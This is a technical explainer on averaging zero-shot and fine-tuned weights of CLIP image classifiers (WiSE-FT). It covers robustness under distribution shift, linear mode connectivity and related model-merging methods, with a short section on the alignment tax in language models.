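# Interpolating Zero-Shot and Fine-Tuned Weights: Robustness in Vision Models and What Carried Over to Aligned Language Models

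## Zero-shot image classifiers and what fine-tuning costs them

Weight interpolation combines two neural networks of identical design by taking a weighted average of each pair of corresponding parameters. Researchers use it to repair a side effect of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to one dataset. Fine-tuning improves a model on data like the new examples but often makes it worse on other data. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) showed in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* that averaging an image classifier's weights from before and after fine-tuning recovers much of the lost performance. Others have since tried the same averaging on language models.

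An image classifier takes a picture and picks a label from a list. The usual benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and for years people usually built classifiers by training them on its 1.28 million labelled examples. A network trained this way can output only those 1,000 labels.

### How CLIP classifies without examples

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, gets its labels from language instead. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text and trained two networks on the pairs. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns each caption into a vector of the same length. A batch of N image-caption pairs has N × N possible pairings, of which only N are real. Training adjusts both encoders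 so that the vectors of the real pairs point in similar directions (their cosine similarity is high) and those of the N² − N false pairs do not. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

The team chose this matching task because it made learning more efficient. They had first trained a model to predict captions word for word, and it learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occur, regardless of order. Replacing the simpler model's word prediction with matching made learning about four times more efficient again.

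Nothing in the training mentions a class. To make a classifier, one writes every class name into a caption ("a photo of a lemon"), runs the text encoder over all the captions, and keeps the resulting vectors. A new picture then goes through the image encoder, and the prediction is the class whose caption vector is most similar to the picture's. Write g(x) for the vector of image x and make the caption vectors the columns of a matrix W, and the whole procedure is

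f(x) = g(x)ᵀW

which is an ordinary linear classifier. Only the origin of W is unusual, since it comes from class names and not from labelled pictures. CLIP used in this way is a zero-shot model, a pre-trained model put to a task without training on that task's examples.

The wording of the captions affects accuracy. ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, and the word "crane" alone could mean either. Putting the class name into the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text vectors from 80 different templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2%, the same as the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on all 1.28 million labelled photographs. It did much worse on specialised tasks, and Radford and colleagues list satellite images, German traffic signs and counting objects among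 its weaknesses. Anyone with labelled data for such a task has good reason to fine-tune.

### Logits, confidence and two kinds of fine-tuning

The numbers in f(x) are logits, which are raw scores, one per class, with no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The largest probability is the model's confidence in its prediction. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. For a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

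The common summary figure is the expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m and n is their total number. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 48 right, and makes 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right. It is 10 points overconfident in the 90% bin and exact in the 60% bin, so its error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points. Accuracy and calibration can come apart completely: multiplying every logit by ten changes no prediction and inflates every confidence.

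Fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and adjusts them on labelled examples to raise the probability of the correct labels. Last-layer fine-tuning changes only W, while end-to-end fine-tuning changes every parameter, including those in the image encoder. End-to-end fine-tuning is more flexible and usually reaches higher accuracy on the data it trains on, but it can also disrupt far more of what the model learned in pre-training.

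### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

Fine-tuning's disturbance to a model shows up only when the model is tested on other kinds of data. The kind of data used for fine-tuning, here ImageNet photographs, is called the reference distribution, and a difference between it and the test data is called a distribution shift. Wortsman and colleagues relied mainly on five shifts derived from ImageNet. All five are natural, meaning that nobody altered the images to fool a classifier.

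- ImageNetV2 is a replication. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection process as closely as they could and gathered 10,000 new photographs.
- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 renditions (paintings, toys, embroidery, origami) of 200 ImageNet classes, which Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered mostly from Flickr.
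- ImageNet Sketch, introduced in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes.
- ObjectNet, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, shows objects against random backgrounds and from random angles; according to the reanalysis *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), 113 of its 313 categories are also in ImageNet.
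- ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept precisely because ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong.

Recht and colleagues found that models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, the mildest of these changes, even though the new photographs were meant to be of the same kind as the old. The models' ranking barely changed, and a model's accuracy on the new set was close to 1.11 times its accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points. Raw accuracy under shift is therefore a poor measure of robustness, because a model can score higher on ImageNetV2 just by being better at ImageNet.

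Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtracted the part that ordinary progress predicts. They called the remainder effective robustness:

ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f))

Here Acc_ref(f) is the accuracy of model f on the reference distribution, and Acc_shift(f) is its accuracy under shift. The baseline function β, fitted to models trained on the reference data alone, predicts a standard model's accuracy under shift from its reference accuracy. A standard model has ρ near zero.

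Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline is β(x) = x − 20, so standard models lose 20 points under the shift. A hypothetical zero-shot model scores 75% on the reference data and 70% under shift. The baseline predicts 55% under shift, so the model's effective robustness ρ is 15 points. After fine-tuning, the model scores 85% on the reference data and 68% under shift. The baseline now predicts 65%, so ρ is 3 points. Accuracy under shift fell by only 2 points, but effective robustness fell by 12 because the baseline predicted a 10-point gain. Effective robustness is not a substitute for accuracy, since a model with poor accuracy can still have high effective robustness.

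Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models this way, 86 of which had some feature meant to make them robust, such as special data augmentation or training against adversarial examples. These features did little or nothing on most of the natural shifts. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied data. Even that improved results on the replicated and re-photographed test sets by only around one or two points, and one network trained on 300 million images showed no gain.

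The negative result does not hold for every natural shift. In the paper that introduced ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues used two augmentation methods to cut a ResNet-50's error on that dataset from 63.9% to 53.2%, and took this as clear evidence that such interventions can help with natural shifts. Taori and colleagues confirm a gain of this kind in their own analysis of ImageNet-R. But Hendrycks and colleagues found no method that helped on every shift they tried, which leaves the weaker claim that, as of 2020, no known intervention worked on all natural shifts.

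### What fine-tuning did to CLIP

Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shift. They then fine-tuned only the last layer, by fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's image features on the ImageNet training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equate with roughly three years of progress, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. They could not confidently explain the result, and they left open whether end-to-end fine-tuning would behave the same way.

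Wortsman and colleagues measured this for CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, the strongest of the released models (ViT-L/14 is the architecture, and 336 pixels is the image size). The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Last layer fine-tuned | End-to-end fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
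| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

End-to-end fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points but lowered average accuracy under distribution shift by 4.8 points. Compared with changing only the last layer, it scored one point higher on ImageNet but four points lower under shift. The effect varied across the shifted datasets. Accuracy fell by more than 12 points on ImageNet-A but rose by about 6 on ImageNetV2, which was built to resemble the training data.

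End-to-end fine-tuning raises accuracy on ImageNetV2 but removes most or all of the model's effective robustness there. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) gives a fitted β for ImageNetV2, a straight line on the scale log(a / (1 − a)), where a is accuracy. For the accuracies in the table, it predicts 64.7% for the zero-shot model and 76.9% for the end-to-end one, so effective robustness falls from about 5.8 points to roughly zero. The second figure is slightly uncertain because the end-to-end model's ImageNet accuracy of 86.2% is above that of the best model in the collection of Recht and colleagues (82.9%), so the baseline has to be extrapolated. The simpler straight-line formula from Recht and colleagues leaves about one point of effective robustness.

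ImageNet accuracy alone does not show how well a fine-tuned model handles distribution shift. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten epochs (passes through the data) at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under distribution shift.

To find out when robustness is lost, Andreassen and colleagues took image networks that Google had pre-trained on very large labelled collections, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and measured effective robustness after every epoch. It rose, peaked partway through, and then fell, even as accuracy on both the reference and the shifted data kept improving. By the end, the model had none left on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks that started from random weights showed little at any stage. The effect therefore does not depend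 on CLIP or on captions. One of the Google networks, used zero-shot through a hand-made mapping between its classes and ImageNet's, had about as much effective robustness as CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower.

One obvious possible explanation for the lost robustness is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network trained on one task and then on another to lose the earlier one. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned a small ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes, its ImageNet accuracy dropped from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet examples back into the training, a technique known as a replay buffer, the network kept 63% accuracy, but its final effective robustness was no better than without them. In that experiment at least, preserving most of the ImageNet accuracy was not enough to preserve robustness. The experiment used one small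 network, so it does not rule out forgetting as a cause, but the other remedies the team tried, such as changing the order of easy and hard examples, also failed. In mid-2021 they had models with high effective robustness and models with high accuracy, but no way to get both in one model. A few months later, Wortsman and colleagues proposed doing so by averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights.

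### The same worry in language models

Language models also go through a second stage of training. A model that has only learned to predict text from the internet is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning) and on people's preferences between its responses (learning from human feedback). Both are forms of alignment training, and both can cause an alignment tax, which is a loss of other abilities or of calibration. For example, a model may become more helpful in conversation but worse at translation, or more confident in its answers than its accuracy warrants. This resembles what can happen when CLIP is fine-tuned, but zero-shot CLIP is already a good ImageNet classifier, whereas a language model fresh from pre-training may follow instructions badly. Averaging the weights from before and after alignment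 training could therefore lose the behaviour that the training was meant to produce. Wortsman and colleagues expected their findings to extend to language but tested only image classification. Experiments on language models are needed to show whether averaging recovers the lost abilities and how much alignment it loses.

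## Averaging the weights of two networks, and when it works

Write θ₀ for a network's weights before further training and θ₁ for its weights afterwards. To interpolate, one picks a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1 and computes, for every parameter,

θ_α = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one, and values in between give models on the straight line connecting them in weight space. For example, a parameter that fine-tuning moved from 0.40 to 0.60 becomes 0.45 at α = 0.25 and 0.50 at α = 0.5. Interpolating involves no training, so trying twenty values of α requires only twenty evaluations. The result is a single network with the same size and speed as the original.

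### Why it should fail

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the average of two good sets of weights need not be good. The smallest example has two weights:

f(x) = w₂·w₁·x

The weights (1, 1) give f(x) = x, and so do the weights (−1, −1), because the minus signs cancel. But their midpoint, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input. Elsewhere on the line between them, the output is (1 − 2α)²·x, which is only x/4 at α = 0.25.

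Larger networks have a similar problem because the hidden units in a layer can be reordered. Suppose a layer has two units, one computing max(0, x) and the other max(0, −x), and the network adds them to get |x|. Swapping the units doesn't change the output. But if we average the two versions, each unit's incoming weight becomes the mean of 1 and −1, which is 0, so the output is again zero everywhere. A layer with n hidden units has n! orderings that all compute the same function, and nothing makes two separately trained networks end up with the same one.

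### Error barriers and shared training

The usual measure of how badly an average fails comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Write E(θ) for the error rate of a network with weights θ. The error barrier between two networks is the highest error anywhere on the straight line between them, minus the mean of their own errors:

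barrier = max_α E(θ_α) − ½·(E(θ₀) + E(θ₁))

If both networks have 8% error and the worst point between them has 90%, the barrier is 82 points. Two networks with a barrier near zero have linear mode connectivity, a term that *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits to Frankle and colleagues. They checked 30 evenly spaced values of α and treated any barrier under 2 points as zero, to allow for noise. Earlier researchers had already found curved low-error paths between separately trained networks, but a curved path doesn't ensure that the average of the two networks' weights has low error.

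Frankle and colleagues then asked which networks are connected in this way. They took a network with random weights, made two copies, and trained both on the same data, changing only the order of the examples and the random alterations to the images. Copies of a small network for recognising handwritten digits were connected, with error rising by less than a percentage point along the line between them. For every other network they tried, error rose to the level of random guessing. One of these was a ResNet-20 with about 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%.

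Starting from the same random weights was therefore not enough, but the barrier disappeared when the copies also shared the early part of their training. This was the first 3% of training for the ResNet-20 and the first 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Splitting later also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. To check, the team trained the copies of two networks for a full-length run after the split, however late it came, and the barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

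Pre-training is a long period of shared training, so one might expect fine-tuned models to be connected too. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested this by fine-tuning an ImageNet network twice on the same new task, using chest X-rays and several collections of photographs and drawings. They found no barrier between the two fine-tuned networks, but clear barriers between two networks trained on the task from the same random weights. The fine-tuned networks were also much closer together. On one set of photographs, the distance between their weights was 193, compared with 815 for the two networks trained from random weights. They suggest that pre-training leads into a basin, a region of low loss in which the straight line between most pairs of points also has low loss, and that fine-tuning does not leave it.

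These pairs were siblings, two models fine-tuned from the same original, whereas here we average a zero-shot model with its own fine-tuned version. Neyshabur and colleagues measured that distance too, and on three of their four tasks the fine-tuned network was closer to its pre-trained starting point than to its sibling. That is encouraging, but accuracy along the line between the two is meaningful only if the pre-trained model can already do the task. As Wortsman and colleagues point out, this requires a model capable of zero-shot classification, such as CLIP. *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2023) lists this requirement as a limitation of Wortsman and colleagues' method, and adds that not all pre-trained models have the necessary linear connectivity.

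The amount of pre-training seems to matter. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) pre-trained a ResNet-50 on the 100-class benchmark CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with small disturbances to the weights during fine-tuning. Barriers between the resulting networks were near zero after extended pre-training, larger when fine-tuning started from earlier pre-training checkpoints, and largest when it started from random weights. Pre-training on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 was less stable, so the choice of pre-training data may matter too.

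Two models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network on the same data may still not average well, particularly for language. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied fine-tuned text classifiers on three tasks and found large barriers between some pairs. On each task the models formed clusters, with barriers between clusters but not within them. The clusters also behaved differently on unfamiliar data. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, one cluster acted as if word order did not matter, and another relied on syntactic shortcuts.

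Training settings can break the connection in vision models too. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) averaged networks from many fine-tuning runs. This worked when the runs shared their starting weights and used moderate settings. The average could be worse than the individual networks when the settings varied to extremes or the runs started from different classifier layers.

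### When only the last layer changes

In one case averaging weights cannot go wrong in the way the two-weight example did. CLIP's logits are g(x)ᵀW. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer W, both parents turn an image into the same vector g(x), and

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)·W₀ + α·W₁] = (1 − α)·g(x)ᵀW₀ + α·g(x)ᵀW₁

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two models' logits, so averaging the weights is exactly equivalent to an output ensemble, which runs both models and averages their predictions. Whenever the two original models agree on a label, the averaged model gives that label too, so its accuracy is at least the share of images that both original models classify correctly.

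With deeper layers the equality breaks down, and the two-weight network shows by how much. Let the parents have weights (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂). Multiplying out the averaged weights gives

f_α(x) = [(1 − α)·a₁a₂ + α·b₁b₂]·x − α(1 − α)(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂)·x

The part in square brackets is the output ensemble, and the rest is the discrepancy from averaging weights instead of outputs. For the parents (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the discrepancy at the midpoint is −x, which cancels the ensemble's output of x. For the parents (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.9), it is only 0.0025x. The discrepancy contains the product of the two differences between the parents' weights, so it shrinks much faster than the differences do. Ramé and colleagues show more generally that, when the weights are close together, the gap between the averaged network and the ensemble shrinks with the square of the largest distance between any member's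 weights and the average.

In the two-weight network, the discrepancy also disappears if only one of the weights changes. This is not true of real networks, because they apply a non-linear function between layers. Suppose the first layer computes max(0, w₁x) and the second passes the result on unchanged. For x = 1, the weights w₁ = 1 and w₁ = −1 give outputs of 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. The averaged weight is 0, which gives an output of 0.

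Despite this, weight averages and output ensembles can perform almost equally well. Ramé and colleagues compared them using 20 fine-tuned networks on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections that each contain several kinds of image. When the classifier layer started from random weights, the weight average scored 66.8% and the ensemble 67.1%. When the team trained the classifier layer first, the weight average scored 67.6% and the ensemble 67.2%.

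### The condition observed for CLIP

No exact equality holds for end-to-end fine-tuning, so Wortsman and colleagues had to measure how models along the line perform. The error barrier is poorly suited to this because a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version often differ in accuracy. On ImageNet-A, for example, the smaller CLIP model ViT-B/16 scored 49.8% zero-shot and 36.7% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model has the highest error on the line, so the formula gives a barrier of more than 6 points, even though every average did better than the fine-tuned model.

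Wortsman and colleagues therefore compared each averaged model with the weighted mean of its parents' accuracies. On ImageNet and all five shifted test sets, they found that

Acc(θ_α) ≥ (1 − α)·Acc(θ₀) + α·Acc(θ₁)

for every α. If the parents are equally accurate, this amounts to saying that there is no barrier. If they are not, it still allows accuracy to fall as α moves towards the weaker parent.

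The weighted mean is a fair baseline because anyone who has both models can reach it without averaging their weights. They can use the fine-tuned model for each image with probability α and the zero-shot model otherwise. The expected accuracy is then exactly the right-hand side of the inequality, so an averaged model that scored lower would be worse than choosing between the two at random.

An averaged model can meet this condition without beating both of its parents. On ImageNet-A at α = 0.75, the baseline for the smaller CLIP model is 0.25 × 49.8 + 0.75 × 36.7, or about 40.0%. The averaged model scored 46.0%, which is 6 points above the baseline but almost 4 points below the zero-shot model. At α = 0.25 it scored 54.6%, beating both parents. On each of the six test sets, Wortsman and colleagues found some α at which the averaged model beat both parents. They report this as a separate observation,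 and the condition does not imply it. A model whose accuracy equalled the weighted mean at every α would satisfy the inequality without ever beating its better parent.

### When averaging fails for CLIP

Other ways of fine-tuning CLIP give less reliable results. *Unveiling CLIP Dynamics* (Abdollahpourrostam, Sanyal and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024), a workshop paper, varied the learning rate and data augmentation (random alterations to the training images, such as cropping), and looked for barriers between the zero-shot model and each fine-tuned one. Averaging tended to improve accuracy under distribution shift more when there was no barrier. Smaller learning rates and training without augmentation consistently gave lower error under shift. The link between barriers and gains is a correlation, though. A high learning rate might create a barrier and also damage the fine-tuned model in some other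 way, so the barrier might not be the cause of the poor result.

The paper's first author, Abdollahpoorrostam, followed it up alone in *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024). It defines the barrier for CLIP as the rise in loss on the shifted data above the zero-shot model's loss, and the gain as the best accuracy on the line minus the zero-shot accuracy. If no average improves on the zero-shot model, averaging has failed, and the best choice is α = 0. Among nine CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-A, some showed large gains and others failed. Wortsman and colleagues had reported that averaging removed the trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift, even at a learning rate that made the fine-tuned model much less robust. The failures among the nine models show that one cannot rely on averaging to do this for every fine-tuning recipe.

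To locate the problem, Abdollahpoorrostam interpolated one layer at a time and kept the zero-shot weights everywhere else. Layers were treated as suspect if random changes to their weights hardly affected the loss. In two of the failing models, setting a random half of the weights in these layers to zero before averaging prevented the collapse in accuracy. This suggests that a few layers can be enough to make averaging fail, though two models are limited evidence.

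More recently, *MergeTune* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses linear mode connectivity to guide further training of a fine-tuned CLIP-type model, aiming to recover pre-trained knowledge that fine-tuning had damaged. One disadvantage compared with plain interpolation is that it requires this further training.

### How it differs from related methods

Papers often discuss weight interpolation together with several other techniques for combining models. An output ensemble avoids barriers because it leaves each network intact, and it can combine networks of different designs. However, it takes more compute because every input has to go through every network.

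Another technique averages a network's weights from different steps of a single training run. Ramé and colleagues note that the models averaged this way are mostly similar, because they differ only in the number of training steps. Weight interpolation also combines two points from one run, but its starting point is the zero-shot model, which has abilities that later points may have lost.

A model soup is an average of several models fine-tuned from the same starting weights, usually with different training settings:

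θ_soup = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M) / M

where each θ here stands for a different fine-tuned model. *Model soups*, the paper that introduced the name, describes a uniform version that averages all of them and a greedy version. The greedy version goes through the models from best to worst on held-out data and keeps each one only if it improves the average. A soup need not contain the zero-shot model at all. Its purpose is to make use of all the runs in a search over training settings, where the normal practice is to keep the best one and discard the others. On DomainBed, an average of this kind over 60 runs scored 68.0% for Ramé and colleagues, compared with 67.1% for an average along one well-chosen run.

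A task vector is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, τ = θ₁ − θ₀. Since θ_α = θ₀ + α·τ, adding a scaled task vector to the original model is the same as interpolating the weights when there is only one task and α is between 0 and 1. Adding the vectors of several tasks, or subtracting a vector to weaken a behaviour, is not interpolation between the original and fine-tuned weights.

Extrapolation uses the interpolation formula with α above 1, which pushes the weights further in the direction that fine-tuning moved them. The parameter that went from 0.40 to 0.60 becomes 0.70 at α = 1.5. The weighted mean of the parents' accuracies no longer works as a baseline, because α is no longer a probability. Good results between the parents are also weak evidence about results beyond them. In the two-weight network with parents (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both parents output x, but at α = 1.5 the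 output is 4x.

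## Robust fine-tuning: averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned model

Wortsman and colleagues used weight interpolation to fine-tune CLIP without giving up its robustness. They presented the method at CVPR 2022 as WiSE-FT, short for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning". It fine-tunes the model as usual, then averages the fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot weights. Most of the technical detail concerns keeping the two sets of weights comparable.

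### The procedure

The model being fine-tuned has two parts, CLIP's image encoder and a classification layer W. The text encoder is used only to build the initial W, a zero-shot classifier, from the class names. Because fine-tuning starts from this W rather than random numbers, each column represents the same class before and after training, so averaging the two versions makes sense.

The scale of W also matters. CLIP's raw scores are cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so a softmax over 1,000 of them can't give any class a high probability. Even a score of 1 for the right class and −1 for all the others would give the right class a probability of only 0.7%. CLIP therefore learns a temperature, a number that rescales the similarities before the softmax. Wortsman and colleagues build this number into W at the start and then fine-tune without a separate temperature. They also keep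 normalising the image vectors to length one, as the zero-shot classifier requires.

The fine-tuning is standard. By default, it runs for ten epochs with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the only data augmentation is a random square crop of each image.

The last step, which takes a few lines of code, loads the saved zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, checks that both files contain the same parameters, and computes (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁ for each one. The encoder and the classifier use the same α. If only the last layer was fine-tuned, only the two versions of W need averaging, and the result is the same as ensembling the two models' outputs.

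### ImageNet and its five shifts

The main experiment used CLIP ViT-L/14@336px. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Last layer fine-tuned | End-to-end fine-tuned | Last layer, α = 0.5 | Last layer, best α | End-to-end, α = 0.5 | End-to-end, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 85.3 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
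| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 90.3 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 71.1 | 72.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.4 |

At α = 0.5, averaging the zero-shot and end-to-end fine-tuned weights gives a model that scores 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% under distribution shift, which is 0.6 and 8.3 points higher than the fine-tuned model. The averaged model beats both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on each of the six test sets, though it leads the zero-shot model by only 0.4 points on ImageNet-R.

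End-to-end fine-tuning left the model 4 points less accurate under shift than last-layer fine-tuning. But when each fine-tuned model was averaged with the zero-shot model at α = 0.5, the end-to-end version was 1 point more accurate under shift and 3.1 points more accurate on ImageNet. So the robustness of a fine-tuned model on its own is a poor guide to how robust its average with the zero-shot model will be.

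Averaging also recovers some of the effective robustness lost in fine-tuning. On ImageNetV2, the straight-line baseline from Recht and colleagues gives about 5.7 points of effective robustness for the zero-shot model, 1.3 for the end-to-end model and 3.4 for their average (the last two again by extrapolation). The averaged model is the most accurate of the three on ImageNetV2, but part of its lead comes from being better at ImageNet in general.

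These results also hold for other values of α. At every value the team tried from 0.4 to 0.75, the end-to-end average was at least as accurate as the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and more accurate than the zero-shot model under shift. Averaging also helped the smaller ViT-B/16, which scored 81.7% on ImageNet and 63.0% under shift at α = 0.5, compared with 81.3% and 53.8% for the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning only the last layer takes little compute, so the team could repeat it on every CLIP model. In those tests, averaging improved accuracy under shift for models whose pre-training compute differed by orders of magnitude, with little or no loss on ImageNet.

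### Other shifts and other tasks

Wortsman and colleagues also tested six shifts unrelated to the five above. FMoW contains satellite images, and its score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst. iWildCam contains animal photographs from automatic cameras in new locations. Its score, macro F1, combines precision and recall for each species and then averages across species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are reproductions of CIFAR-10, and the last two test sets contain video frames. The gain column compares the average at α = 0.5 with the fine-tuned model.

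| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 3.5 |
| iWildCam | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | 9.0 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | 23.2 |

Performance on the matching reference data fell by at most 0.3 points and often rose. The two largest gains are less impressive than they look. On both video sets the averaged model is still worse than the zero-shot model, by 0.4 points on one and 6.1 on the other, so averaging mostly undid damage that fine-tuning had caused. Someone who cared only about YTBB-Robust would have done better not to fine-tune at all. (For the video sets the team fine-tuned only the last layer.)

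The results on FMoW and iWildCam are more surprising, because the zero-shot model is bad at both. On iWildCam it scores 15.5, yet averaging it equally with the fine-tuned model raised the fine-tuned model's score from 39.9 to 46.1. Later results on iWildCam are mixed. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, found that averaging at α = 0.5 was the only method they tried that significantly improved CLIP's robustness there, both with the full training set and with much smaller subsets. But *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) applied the same α to a range of fine-tuning methods and reports that it made them worse on iWildCam, though it improved all of them on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other kinds of image on which zero-shot CLIP is strong.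 The paper links the iWildCam failure to CLIP's poor zero-shot performance. That may be part of the reason, but Wortsman and colleagues also got their gain with a weak zero-shot model, so how the other model was fine-tuned probably matters too.

Averaging also helped on the very data that fine-tuning was meant for. At α = 0.5 it improved test accuracy over end-to-end fine-tuning on all seven datasets tried:

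- 0.6 points on ImageNet
- 0.7 on CIFAR-10
- 1.1 on CIFAR-100
- 1.6 on Food-101
- 1.7 on Stanford Cars
- 2.5 on SUN397, a set of scenes
- 2.8 on Describable Textures

On CIFAR-10, averaging the weights cut the error from 1.4% to 0.7%. Wortsman and colleagues call these gains surprising, since standard fine-tuning directly optimises for accuracy on that kind of data and averaging then moves the weights away from the values that fine-tuning produced.

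Many applications have only a few labelled pictures, so the team repeated the test on the same seven datasets with 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 examples per class, fine-tuning only the last layer. With one example per class, the zero-shot model beat the fine-tuned one on average, and small values of α worked best. With more examples, the fine-tuned model took the lead and the best α rose. Averaged over the datasets, a suitable α beat both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. A useful rule of thumb is to choose a smaller α, which stays closer to the zero-shot model, when there is less data for fine-tuning.

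They also compared WiSE-FT with CoOp, which keeps CLIP's weights fixed and learns a better caption made of vectors that need not correspond to real words. Both methods used ViT-B/16 and 16 training images per class. CoOp reached 71.7% on ImageNet and 75.3% on ImageNet-R. Averaging at α = 0.5 gave 73.0% and 77.6% with last-layer fine-tuning, and 72.4% and 78.5% with end-to-end fine-tuning. With so little data, end-to-end fine-tuning no longer gave the best ImageNet accuracy, though it still did better on ImageNet-R.

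### Other pre-trained models

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with other models to check whether CLIP was a special case. ALIGN resembles CLIP but was trained on a different set of image-caption pairs. BASIC belongs to the same family and comes in a medium and a large version (BASIC-M and BASIC-L). For BASIC, the team fine-tuned the text encoder as well as the image encoder, using a contrastive loss and only half of the ImageNet training data.

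The ViT-H/14 model differs most because it wasn't trained on captions. It was trained to classify the pictures in JFT-300M, a large labelled collection with about 18,000 classes. To get a zero-shot classifier from it, the team matched ImageNet's classes to JFT's by hand and copied the corresponding columns of the last layer. They found a match for 973 of the 1,000 classes. They prevented all the models along the line from predicting the other 27 and counted pictures of those classes as errors.

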